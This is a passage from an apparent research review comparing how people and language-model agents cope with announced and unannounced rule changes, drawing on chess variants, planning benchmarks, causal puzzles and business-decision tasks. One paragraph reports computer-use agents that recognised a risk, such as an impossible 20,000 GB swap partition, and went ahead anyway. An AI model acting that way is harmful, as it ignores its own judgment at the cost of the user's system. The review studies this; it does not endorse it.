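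After each announcement, both pictures appeared at least twice before the newly dangerous one came with a shock. The instructed participants' responses had already reversed by then, so the announcement alone was enough to change them. This comparison covers only the 20 instructed participants who had learned to tell the pictures apart before the first swap. The researchers used the same criterion to select 20 uninstructed participants for their main analyses.

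Atlas and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to these responses. After each picture, the expected chance of a shock, *V*, moves a fraction α of the way towards what happened:

*V* ← *V* + α(outcome − *V*),

where the outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for none. They added a parameter ρ for the effect of the announcement. At ρ = 1 the two pictures swap their values as soon as the participant hears the news, and at ρ = 0 the news has no effect. The best fit was 0.943 for the instructed group and 0 for the uninstructed group. Fits to individual people were less extreme, averaging 0.69 and 0.10.

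The uninstructed group's fitted learning rate (α) was low, at 0.042. The dangerous picture appeared 12 times between swaps, so a learner at this rate who started with no expectation of a shock would move 1 − 0.958¹² ≈ 40% of the way to the correct value before the roles changed again. The average of the individual fits, 0.11, gives about 75%. People were aware of the changes even though they responded slowly. When asked afterwards how many reversals there had been, participants answered 3.2 on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

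Brain scans showed that activity in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions involved in learning about value, updated with the instructions. Activity in the amygdala, which is involved in learning about threats, did not, and the shocks influenced it similarly in both groups. A person can thus respond correctly to an announcement while part of the brain still follows the old pairings.

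### When an instruction goes out of date

Announcements can also make people persist in the behaviour they describe. Behavioural psychologists call behaviour that follows a verbal instruction rule-governed, and behaviour shaped by its consequences contingency-governed. Here "rule" means the instruction, not a rule of the game. B. F. Skinner illustrated the difference with a blacksmith and an apprentice who both pump a bellows. The blacksmith watches the fire, while the apprentice, in another room, follows a rhyme about how fast to pump. If the fire goes out, the blacksmith stops, but the apprentice may keep pumping.

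In *Uninstructed Human Responding*, Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981) had college students press a telegraph key to earn points worth money. At first only slow pressing earned points. When the experimenters later relaxed this requirement, the students who had learned from the results to press slowly usually sped up, while those who had received a demonstration and written instructions usually didn't.

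*Instructional Influence on Human Performance* (Shimoff and Matthews, 1980), an earlier technical report, gives counts for what appear to be the same experiments. The instructed students read "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work," which was true when they read it. All the students also read that their task was to earn as many points as they could, and nothing signalled the later rule change. The equivalent in the red-key game would be a prompt that still included a once-accurate tip about the red key after the exit had stopped accepting it.

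In the first experiment, a press counted only if at least three seconds had passed since the previous one, and points became available about every 15 seconds. When the three-second requirement ended, 6 of the 11 uninstructed students sped up within the session, compared with 3 of the 10 instructed ones. This experiment is a poor test of goal pursuit, because pressing faster could barely increase a student's earnings.

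The second experiment corrected this. Each press that met the requirement had a one-in-four chance of earning a point, and the minimum wait fell from four seconds to one. Not counting the time needed to collect points, a student who pressed every four seconds earned a point every 16 seconds on average, and one who pressed every second earned a point every 4 seconds. Four of the six uninstructed students sped up, all within ten minutes. Three of the eight instructed students also sped up, but all three took longer to do so.

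These groups are small. If instructions made no difference, a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur by chance about 24% of the time in the first experiment and 30% in the second. The delay among the instructed students who did speed up is some further evidence that instructions had an effect. Shimoff and Matthews also report that most of the instructed students who stayed slow had encountered the new conditions, so these students had evidence of the change but did not act on it.

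The content of the instruction seems to matter. Shimoff and Matthews told three more students that their task was to solve the problem of how to earn the most points. Every 12 minutes, the minimum wait then switched between four seconds and one second. One student pressed 174, 225, 128 and 255 times in the four periods, and another pressed 126, 293, 197 and 338 times, both speeding up whenever the wait got shorter. The third student showed no clear pattern. With three students and no comparison group, the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that telling people what to find out leaves them more adaptable than telling them what to do.

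People can also know about a change without acting on it. In another of their experiments, students wrote down what they thought earned points on each of two buttons. The students usually described this accurately before they pressed appropriately, but they often kept pressing inappropriately after their descriptions had become accurate. An agent's correct answer to a question about the rules is therefore weak evidence that it will act on them.

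A correct performance can hide the same problem. In *Rule-governed behavior and sensitivity to changing consequences of responding*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) had people move a light through a maze by pressing buttons. Every two minutes the requirement alternated between 18 presses and a single press after a pause of at least six seconds, so the best strategy was to press quickly under the first and slowly under the second. In a companion study, *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) gave 55 students the same two requirements for two sessions, then a third session in which nothing earned points. They gave some students no advice about speed and told others to press slowly, quickly, or both.

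Some students who had been told what to do and some who had worked it out pressed at the right speeds in the first two sessions. When the points stopped, only those whose pressing pattern could not have come from the experimenter's advice adjusted it. The others had earned points in the same way without learning to respond to the points themselves. They are the human equivalent of an agent that succeeds after an announcement because it follows the text.

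Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, reviewed this literature and found weaker evidence than the effect's reputation suggests. They selected 21 studies from 1,464 records, of which only 11 had the comparison group and data needed to judge whether instructions made people less adaptable. In these studies, the instructed groups tended to stick more to behaviour that had earned rewards before the change. But none of the studies had checked whether its uninstructed group was a suitable comparison. The instructed people might, for instance, have learned the original routine better and so had more to unlearn. Kissi and colleagues counted only the direction of each difference, not its size or statistical significance, and concluded that the evidence for the effect is only preliminary.

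The evidence for quick switching after announced changes and slow detection of unannounced ones also comes from separate experiments. Atlas and colleagues announced every swap to their instructed group, so those participants never had to detect one. To show both effects in the same people, an experimenter would have to announce one change and then make another without announcing it. The same sequence would be easy to run in the red-key game, with an announced switch to the blue key in round six and an unannounced switch back in round eleven.

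### Devaluation for a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber propose adapting outcome devaluation to a language-model agent to study compulsive behaviour. The experimenter trains one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding particular responses to particular cues. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test that follows gives no feedback. A fresh conversation would not erase this agent's routine, because the routine is in its weights rather than only in its prompt, as it is for the red-key agent.

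Schulz and Scheuber derive predictions from two theories of why an agent might keep responding for a worthless outcome, but they have not run this devaluation experiment. If the agent's goal-directed control is weak, it should persist after both brief and long training and know little about which response earns which outcome. If its habits are too strong, it should persist only after long training and still have that knowledge. Blocking the internal pathway from cue to response should restore sensitivity to the outcome only in the agent with strong habits.

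This design allows either a silent or an announced change, with the same predictions for both. That is a gap when testing a language-model agent, because success in the announced version alone could mean only that the agent followed the text.

Schulz and Scheuber raise the more general objection that a language model may reproduce the habit pattern because its training text includes books and papers on how habits form. They suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result in advance, and discounting any success those models predict. They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it was given accounts of traumatic events. Three models from other developers, all of which reported not knowing the study, predicted the size and direction of the change for a human reader. The published result therefore can't show whether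 GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing familiar text.

One proposal for changes made by training is to test a "told copy", an untrained copy of the agent that reads the training history in its prompt. If it behaves like the trained copy, reading a description was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the evidence is weaker, because a description in the prompt may not have the same effect as training.

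Schulz and Scheuber also accept that devaluation tasks are simple enough for an agent to solve in many ways, so researchers can learn little from behaviour alone about the process behind it. Their most informative test is therefore to block the pathway, which changes the agent's internal workings but not its input. To do this, researchers need to identify separate habit and goal-directed components. Schulz and Scheuber say this is rarely possible in current architectures because their internal representations are entangled.

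## Experiments in which the change is stated in words

Experiments with altered chess suggest that announced tests are hard enough to be worth running, even though the agent doesn't have to detect the change. Strong models with the changed rule in their prompt still make much worse moves than they do under the ordinary rules.

### Chess with exploding captures

Atomic chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation, but every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any pieces on adjacent squares except pawns. A player who blows up the enemy king wins at once. These rules overturn some basic chess knowledge. Suppose a white knight attacks the pawn on f7, next to the black king on e8. In ordinary chess, Black can often ignore the threat because the king can take the knight after it captures the pawn. In atomic chess, the knight's capture destroys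 the king and ends the game.

Co and Konuganti, in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI on 200 positions where the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent reads first, contained the atomic rule word for word. They measured Win% loss, the drop in the estimated chance of winning that a move causes. In a hypothetical case where the best move keeps a player's chance at 60% and the agent's move leaves it at 45%, the loss is 15 points. The models' average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as high under the stated atomic rule as under ordinary rules.

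In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti use a filter called "variant divergence" to keep only positions where the ordinary best move has a very different value under the two sets of rules. Experimenters can make the filter stricter or looser. Half of the 200 positions came from ordinary games on the chess site Lichess and half from atomic games there, according to Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*. Without the filter, the gap between the two rules was hidden, because a good ordinary move is often a decent atomic move too. An agent could therefore ignore the announcement and still look as if it had adapted.

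The filter also means that the ratio describes play where old knowledge does the most harm, not average play at atomic chess. A fourfold increase could be a rise from 2 points to 8 or from 10 to 40, and only the larger rise would usually decide a game. The models have also presumably read far more about ordinary chess, so they might play atomic chess worse even if nothing drew them towards the old moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models played decently in positions like those they had probably met in training, and worse elsewhere. Co and Konuganti used identical positions under both rules, which controls for an unfamiliar position but not for an unfamiliar rule.

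When Co and Konuganti removed the rule from the prompt, performance collapsed, so the models were making some use of the text. More reasoning effort reduced the losses in atomic chess but did not close the gap. In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti conclude that the models can partly use the altered rule but often fail to apply it when choosing a move. All four papers report the same two models and the same range of ratios, so they are best counted as one body of evidence.

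### Refuting a move and then playing it

Co and Konuganti also read the models' reasoning. Sometimes an agent correctly worked out that a move was bad under atomic rules and then submitted it. They call this unpropagated refutation (in chess, to refute a move is to show why it fails). An agent might write that taking a bishop would blow up its own queen, and then take the bishop.

An agent that does this hasn't misunderstood the rule. Experimenters usually check understanding separately. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) described a chessboard on which bishops and knights had swapped starting squares, and asked models whether short openings were legal. Of 400 openings, half were legal only on the ordinary board and half only on the altered one. The experimenters also asked each model where the eight pieces started, to confirm that it understood the new board. The refuting agent does something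 harder than this check requires, because it applies the rule to a particular move, but it still chooses wrongly. Similarly, the students described a button's new requirement correctly while pressing at the old speed.

Models sometimes disregard text in their prompt even when no rule has changed. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models playing ordinary chess sometimes chose an illegal move although they already had a list of the legal ones. This is a reason to measure each agent under both sets of rules, as Co and Konuganti did. Such mistakes should raise losses under the ordinary rules too, so only the additional losses under the changed rules need another explanation.

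The harness can also keep an agent from playing according to what it knows. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) studied chess agents that improve with experience by keeping notes and code. GPT-5.5 wrote notes and code checks forbidding an early knight capture on e5 when the opponent could take the knight back. But its opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, supplied a move before the checks ran. In a later test game the agent played the forbidden capture, a blunder worth more than two and a half pawns, and lost. The mistake continued even as the number of rules against it grew. The order in which the software ran explains this failure, but it is a less likely explanation in atomic chess, where the agent itself submitted the move it had just refuted.

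A similar gap between reasoning and action appears outside games. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes agents operating a computer that recognised a risk, or suggested a safer option, and then carried out the risky action anyway. One request was for a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space that serves as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. Some agents justified going ahead by saying that the user had asked for it. Such an agent may be following its instructions too literally. That explanation does not fit an agent that plays a losing move in atomic chess, because nobody asked for the move, and the rule and the goal of winning are both reasons not to play it.

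Success after an announcement is therefore not trivial, because the atomic rule doesn't specify a move. To play well on the filtered positions, an agent must reject the move that ordinary chess favours and find another. Failure can't come from missing the change, but it doesn't show that the agent wasn't trying to win, since the same agents played much worse when they weren't told the rule.

### Announcements that arrive as feedback

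An experimenter can also state a rule only after the agent breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this with 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. The tasks are not games and the agent only writes plans, but it has to revise them as a player would after a failed move.

Each task has a hidden list of constraints. Some concern the world ("there is no iron at home") and some concern the user, who may dislike tools that produce high heat. The agent proposes a plan, and other language models check it against the list. A simulated user then reveals the constraints that the plan violated, and the agent tries again. A run ends when a plan violates no constraints, when the turns run out, or when the agent goes two turns in a row without violating a new constraint, because it is then probably repeating violations it already knows about.

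Only the constraints on the world resemble a rule change, since a user's preference is closer to a change of goal. Both apply from the start, so they are hidden rules, and the model's expectations about a normal household serve as the old routine.

Liu and colleagues built the lists by asking several models for plans, turning the tools in those plans into constraints, and then repeating this with the constraints in place. This removes the obvious solutions first, much as the atomic-chess filter removes positions where the usual move still works. At the middle level of difficulty, tasks averaged about 20 constraints on the world and 22 on the user's side.

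Ten models took the test at this level. A run counted as a success only if the final plan satisfied every constraint and the judges rated it at least 4 out of 5 on each of four points: whether the tools would be available, whether using them that way would physically work, whether the plan would accomplish the task, and whether it was safe.

| Model | Runs ending in a plan that violates no constraint | Runs that succeed |
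|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.34% | 61.89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.23% | 43.32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.35% | 14.38% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the disclosed constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 but succeeded about half as often. Its plans avoided the forbidden tools without always doing the job well. An agent that merely complies with each new piece of text could do the same, so the success rate is the better measure of replanning. That rate depends partly on ratings by language models, which are imperfect judges, although Liu and colleagues found that human raters largely agreed with them.

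Agents also broke constraints they had already been told about, an average of 0.3 times per task for the world's constraints and 0.5 times for the user's. Forgetting explains part of this. When Liu and colleagues repeated all the disclosed constraints at every turn, the share of runs ending in a valid plan typically rose by 5% to 15%. But success rose by less than 3% for three of the four models, so most of the difficulty lay in finding a good plan that satisfied the constraints.

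In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told the agent which of the four qualities its failed plan lacked. Success improved by around 10%, but the share of valid plans fell by roughly 40% for two open models and 20% for two proprietary ones. They suggest that the models fixed the fault described in the latest message and neglected earlier constraints. If so, an announcement can lose its effect when newer text arrives, even if the announcement is still in the prompt.

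The more accurate models also uncovered more new constraints per turn, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that varied replanning helps. Part of the correlation may come from how the test ends, because an agent that gets stuck uncovers no new constraints in its last turns.

### An unexpected event described in the prompt

An older set of planning tests, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), includes a replanning task in which the agent learns of a setback before it writes a new plan. Many of the tests are set in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks with one hand. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

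The researchers created each problem by running a correct plan up to a point where the hand was holding a block, then placing that block on another and emptying the hand. The prompt included one solved example, described the original plan, the steps completed and the facts that had unexpectedly changed, and asked for a new plan to reach the same goal. In a later, expanded version of the paper, GPT-4 solved 289 of 600 problems (48%) and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 40 (7%). When planning from scratch, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 (34%).

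The event changes where a block is, but the hand and blocks work as before, so this is not a rule change. Because the prompt lists the changed facts, the model can ignore the old plan and solve an ordinary planning problem from the new position. Sometimes the old plan remains useful. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), which reused the task, gives an example in which the hand lifts an orange block off a red one and the event puts the orange block back. Repeating that step and continuing with the old plan solves the problem, so an agent that only retries whatever failed would pass.

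Later models are much better at planning from scratch, which is the closest comparison. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems. Some were Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, whereas *PlanBench* had used at most five. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. On four problem sets from *PlanBench*, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash, with or without the paper's added planning system. GPT-5.4 did much worse without it.

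These gains should largely carry over to *PlanBench*'s replanning task, since the prompt turns it into ordinary planning, although that is an inference from a related task. They don't carry over as easily to atomic chess, because the atomic rule contradicts what a model has learned about captures, while the rules of Blocksworld match what it would expect of blocks. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with random letters, and GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only to 231. Even the strongest models got some help from familiar words, but random letters only remove familiar knowledge and don't make it conflict with the rules.

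### How much the text gives away

An announcement can state the change, its consequence or the new plan. Suppose White opens atomic chess by moving a knight to f3. The knight can then reach e5 or g5, and from either square it can capture the pawn on f7 and destroy Black's king. Black can guard both squares by moving the f-pawn one square forward, which is usually a poor reply in ordinary chess.

| What the text states | Possible wording for Black | What Black still has to work out |
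|---|---|---|
| The change | "A capture also removes the pieces around it." | That the knight threatens the king, and how to stop it |
| The consequence | "If the knight takes the pawn on f7, your king is destroyed." | How to stop the knight |
| The new plan | "Move the pawn from f7 to f6." | Nothing |

Co and Konuganti told their agents what the change was, as did Singh and colleagues with their read-only folder. *AdaPlanBench* and *PlanBench* come closer to stating the consequence of the change, because the agent learns which part of its plan has failed or where the blocks now are. The 2025 paper that reused the *PlanBench* task goes a little further by asking a model to read a failed attempt and write one or two suggestions for the next one.

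An agent can also fail by following the plan it is given. In *Agent Plasticity*, GPT-5.6 Luna had a limit of 64 model calls per game. To avoid losing games by running out, it kept a note to play the first move in the list of legal moves without comparing the options. In one test game it followed this note on every move, giving away a knight on its third move and later allowing checkmate. At that stage, 65% of its test moves were the first on the list, up from less than 20% earlier.

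Giving the same agent the same position with each of the three texts would show where it has trouble. If it fails when given the change but succeeds when given the consequence, it had trouble working out what the rule implied. If it succeeds only when given the plan, it had trouble finding a reply. Under unpropagated refutation, by contrast, an agent that has already written down the consequence may gain little from reading it in the prompt and may still play the losing move.

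## Experiments in which the change is silent

Researchers used silent rule changes to test other AI systems before they used them on language models. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on AI systems that meet situations their designers did not foresee. One of its test games was Monopoly. An agent played a run of 100 games, and partway through the evaluators introduced a novelty, such as different dice or rents. They gave separate scores for whether the agent detected the novelty and how well it played.

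The game score and the detection score can each mislead on their own. A Monopoly agent that buys whatever it lands on may keep winning after the rents change, even if it never notices the change. An agent that reports a novelty in every run will catch every real one, so a detection score needs some runs with no novelty or a penalty for false alarms. Replaying the same games and telling the agent when the novelty arrives removes detection from the task, so any remaining drop in performance must come from planning or play.

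A recovery in score is weaker evidence than it seems that a language-model agent noticed a rule change. Many experiments nonetheless record only the score and treat a recovery as a sign that the agent noticed.

### A chemistry that changes halfway

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a text version of the game Alchemy. In each trial the agent gets three stones and twelve potions. Dipping a stone into a potion may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and so its value, which runs from −3 to 15. The agent scores by dropping stones into a cauldron. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each colour of potion does and what each kind of stone is worth. Each trial has new stones and potions, but the chemistry normally stays the same for ten trials, so an agent can learn it in the early trials and use it to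 score more in the later ones.

To test a silent change, Sawyer and colleagues ran 20 trials and replaced the chemistry after the tenth. The prompt gave the range of stone values and explained that potions come in pairs with opposite effects. They left out a sentence from other runs saying that a potion of a given colour always has the same effect, because the change would have made it false. After each trial, the model wrote a summary based on that trial and its previous summary. In the next trial, it saw this summary instead of the full record.

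The baseline was a simple heuristic that dips random stones into random potions, banks any stone that reaches the maximum value, and at the end banks any other stone worth more than zero. It has no memory, so a change of chemistry does not hurt its performance. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed worse after the change and then regained their earlier level. ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini were indistinguishable from the heuristic in the second half.

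ChatGPT-4o had played well and improved during the first ten trials, so it could learn a chemistry, but it failed to learn another after the first stopped working, perhaps because it did not notice the change or because its old conclusions got in the way. OpenAI's o4-mini had not done well in the first half either, so its second-half results are weak evidence about adaptation. Among older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adapted, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo played at a random level throughout.

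The successes depended on the harness. When Sawyer and colleagues removed both the summaries and the information about values and potion pairs, the performance of Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 collapsed after the change. Gemini had beaten the heuristic without them when the chemistry stayed fixed for ten trials, so general weakness at the game doesn't explain its collapse. A summary may help because the model can overwrite an outdated line such as "red potions turn blue stones purple". Without summaries, the prompt still contains every trial played under the old chemistry, and the model has to work out which to ignore. But the experiment removed the summaries and the information together, so it can't show which mattered. Each condition also had only ten runs, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a modest difference between two models.

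### A causal rule that switches

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) used the blicket detector, a puzzle from developmental psychology in which a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The agent places and removes five objects, watches the machine, and then says which objects are blickets and whether the rule is conjunctive (all the blickets must be present) or disjunctive (any one is enough). Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly every time when the rule stayed the same.

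In the silent version, objects A and B together light the machine at first. After a set number of successes, the rule changes so that C alone lights it and A and B do nothing. The prompt describes the two kinds of rule but never mentions that the rule could change, so the change is more fully unannounced than in most such tests. The feedback is informative, because a pair that has worked every time stops working.

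The agent decides when to answer, which complicates scoring. If it answers before the switch, it gives the old rule and is right. The switch happens once the agent has lit the machine a set number of times, so an agent that answers immediately afterward may not have seen its effect, and it gives the old rule and is wrong. Neither outcome is much evidence about the agent's ability to adapt. Alderete and colleagues therefore count separately the runs in which the agent lit the machine at least once more after the switch, and use accuracy in those runs as their main measure.

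When the rule switched after three successes, the plain agent answered correctly in 96 of 110 runs. In 17 of these, it answered before the rule changed. In another 81 runs it lit the machine under the new rule, and it named that rule correctly in 79 of them. It fell into the trap in the remaining 12 runs.

This version was too easy to separate good agents from weak ones, so Alderete and colleagues made the new rule require C, D and E together. They compared three agents over 50 runs each. The first had only the task description. The second also had a written plan with stages for exploring, combining, evaluating and verifying. The third had the plan and a monitor, a smaller model that read the recent messages and judged whether a previously working rule had stopped working.

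| Agent | Answered before the switch (always right) | Caught in the trap (always wrong) | Lit the machine under the new rule, then right | Lit the machine under the new rule, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| With a plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With a plan and a monitor | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

The overall totals are 35, 34 and 45 correct answers, but they don't show how the plan changed the agent's behavior. The agent with the plan experimented longer, met the switch more often, and worked out the new rule in 94% of the runs that counted, compared with 73% for the plain agent. It also fell into the trap twice as often, which cancelled out the benefit in overall accuracy.

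When the monitor judged that the rule had changed, the harness notified the agent and added a stage to the plan to investigate the change. The agent with the monitor was therefore not in a silent condition, because the harness turned the feedback into a partial announcement even though the experimenter disclosed nothing. The notice hardly affected how well the agent identified the new rule (94% against 95%). It mainly kept the agent from answering too early.

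Two features of the scoring make the results harder to interpret. The trap measure counts only the times the machine lit up, so an agent that saw A and B fail after the switch, ignored the failure and answered "A and B" would be counted as trapped, even though it had seen evidence of the change. Some agents probably did this. The monitor can react to the switch only through the messages, and it cut the number of trapped runs from 14 to 3, which would be hard to explain if none of those agents had seen anything unusual. The main measure also includes only agents that had found a set of objects that worked under the new rule, so it leaves out the ones that adapted worst.

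In all eight of its errors in the last column, the plain agent answered that all five objects were blickets. Placing all five on the machine does light it, so the agent had learned that the old answer no longer worked and had found a set that did, but it stopped before narrowing that set down.

Alderete and colleagues note that whenever the agent with a monitor adapted successfully, the monitor's notice had come first, and they call the notice a necessary condition. But the plain agent adapted without a monitor in almost every easy run that counted, so the model itself did not need the notice.

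Some hidden rules in *Learn2Play Bench* contradict common game knowledge, so the feedback also conflicts with what an agent expects, but those expectations come from training. The blicket agent has seen A and B succeed several times in its own transcript, so an experimenter who sees it persist in the old belief knows where that belief came from.

### An opponent that changes strategy

The rules of a game can stay the same while another player changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had language models play this game repeatedly against classical strategies. In one experiment, they switched the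 opponent's strategy partway through the game. The model saw the full history of moves. For comparison, ten people played under the same conditions.

The models reportedly recovered faster than people after the switch (3.7 rounds versus 5.4) and earned more points per round (4.01 versus 3.76).

These numbers deserve little weight. The paper's abstract says the models rival or surpass human adaptability, but its introduction says they adapt more slowly than people. Its text says people cooperated more after the switch, but its results give them a cooperation rate of 62.3% and the model 66.8%. Its checklist states that the research used no human subjects. The reported payoff of 4.01 is also impossible unless it covers different rounds from the 66.8% cooperation rate, because a player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can earn at most 3 in each of those and 5 in each of the others, an average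 of 3.66.

Even a careful version of this experiment would be hard to interpret as a test of goal pursuit. The paper's recovery curves track whether cooperation returns to its level before the switch. But if a friendly opponent starts defecting every time, the best reply is to defect too, so a player that goes back to cooperating is playing worse. Adjusting quickly isn't good evidence of inference either, because tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, adjusts one round after any such switch without representing the opponent at all.

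### A decision rule that drifts

Wang and colleagues offer the best evidence on language-model agents that have to discover a rule change, although the agents make business decisions rather than play a game. Their benchmark, *AdaExploreBench*, records how much an agent explores, what it thinks the rule is, and how well it chooses, so researchers can check whether the three are related.

One of its episodes is set in a factory. The agent reads eight numbers about a work order and chooses one of four interventions, from weakest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence within the line, authorise overtime, or reroute the work elsewhere. Only three of the numbers matter. At first these are the remaining labour hours, the expected time for a machine to recover, and the trend in the line's throughput. The correct intervention is stronger when more hours remain or the recovery is longer,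 and weaker when throughput is rising. After the change, a forecast of machine downtime replaces the recovery time, and rising throughput makes the correct intervention stronger. Labour hours have the same effect as before.

Each episode has 96 cases in 12 batches of 8, and the rule changes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. Before each batch the agent may test up to 16 cases that it designs itself, and it sees the payoff of all four actions on each. The agent loses no points for testing. After the agent submits a batch, the harness masks the finished cases and leaves only their payoffs visible, so the agent can't learn the rule from old cases.

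Wang and colleagues describe the change as unannounced, but they tell the agent in its prompt that the rule "may or may not change", that a change can come only after a completed batch, and that a markedly worse batch means the agent's rule is wrong or has changed. In the terms used here, this is a forewarning with advice on how to detect the change. Agents that fail do so despite this warning, so the same models would probably do no better with no warning at all.

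The tasks include only rule changes that alter the best action in 25% to 75% of ordinary cases. An agent that knew the old rule perfectly and never noticed the change would therefore still choose well in many later cases, as with the shortcut changes in grid games.

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for near misses. For each case, it places the payoff of the chosen action on a scale from the worst available action (0) to the best (1). It then averages over cases and rescales the result against random choice:

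CA = (agent's average − random average) / (1 − random average).

In one factory case after the change, the four payoffs were 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, these become 0.57, 1, 0.02 and 0, and random choice averages 0.40. If this were the only case, choosing the second-best action would score (0.57 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 28%, and choosing the worst would score −66%.

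The table gives the results for all eight models. Change recognition is the score for a model's answers about which factors mattered before and after the change. Re-tests are the cases that a model tested both before and after the change.

| Model | Accuracy with the change | Accuracy without it | Change recognition | Re-tests per episode | Episodes with identical answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
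| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not run | 63.7% | 10.3 | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 47.6% | 7.0 | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 44.5% | 16.0 | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 25.9% | 5.5 | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 0.7 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 10.3% | 0.1 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 13.8% | 1.0 | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 6.3% | 0.2 | 33.3% |

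The adaptation gap is the difference between the two accuracy columns. The paper's average gap of 6.2 points matches the average for six models, excluding Qwen3.5-9B. The average for all seven models that ran both versions is 5.3 points. Neither average includes Gemini, the most accurate model. The gap varies widely between models. DeepSeek beats GPT-6 Sol by 5 points when the rule stays fixed but trails it by 9 when the rule changes, so a test with fixed rules would rank the two in the wrong order for settings where rules change.

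The gap also understates the effect of the change, because about half of each episode comes before it. If DeepSeek does equally well in both versions up to that point, its 14.7-point gap over the whole episode amounts to about 29 points over the later batches. Accuracy in individual batches is consistent with this. The six models that had clearly been beating chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. Their accuracy then rose, but in the last two batches all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their own earlier plateaus.

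GPT-6 Sol is among those six, yet its gap is close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its accuracy already being near its ceiling. Differences in effort probably contributed too. Sol tested 99 cases per episode when the rule changed and only 57 when it didn't, so the extra exploration may have partly offset the damage from the change. With a stable rule, it stopped early and did worse than DeepSeek. An agent can therefore show no adaptation gap and still perform much worse right after the rule changes.

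### Recognising, re-exploring and recovering

The change-recognition score depends on how well a model knew the old rule as well as on whether it recognized the new one, so it is not a detection rate. Each change in the benchmark removes one factor from the rule, adds another, and reverses the direction of a third. The score compares these changes with the differences between the model's two answers, using F1, which balances the share of reported changes that are right against the share of real changes that are reported. A model that never learned the old rule can't name the factor that was removed, however quickly it noticed that its payoffs had fallen. Just before the change, Gemini had identified exactly the right three factors in only 43.8% of episodes and GPT-6 Sol in 38.3%. Their change-recognition scores were 63.7% and 47.6%.

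The share of identical answers is a rougher sign of whether a model noticed the change. GPT-6 Luna repeated its earlier answer exactly in about two thirds of episodes, so in those episodes it had not revised its stated view of the rule. But a different answer doesn't prove that a model noticed. Llama changed its answer in two thirds of episodes and almost never got the change right, which looks more like guessing twice.

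Models noticed replaced factors much more often than reversed ones. Gemini recovered 73.6% of the replacement parts and 27.7% of the reversals, while GPT-6 Sol recovered 57.6% and 21.5%. Reversals are a stricter test because a model has to know the direction both before and after the change. They may also seem less natural. Three human raters read the reasons for each change and judged 94% of the replacements justified, but only 78% of the reversals.

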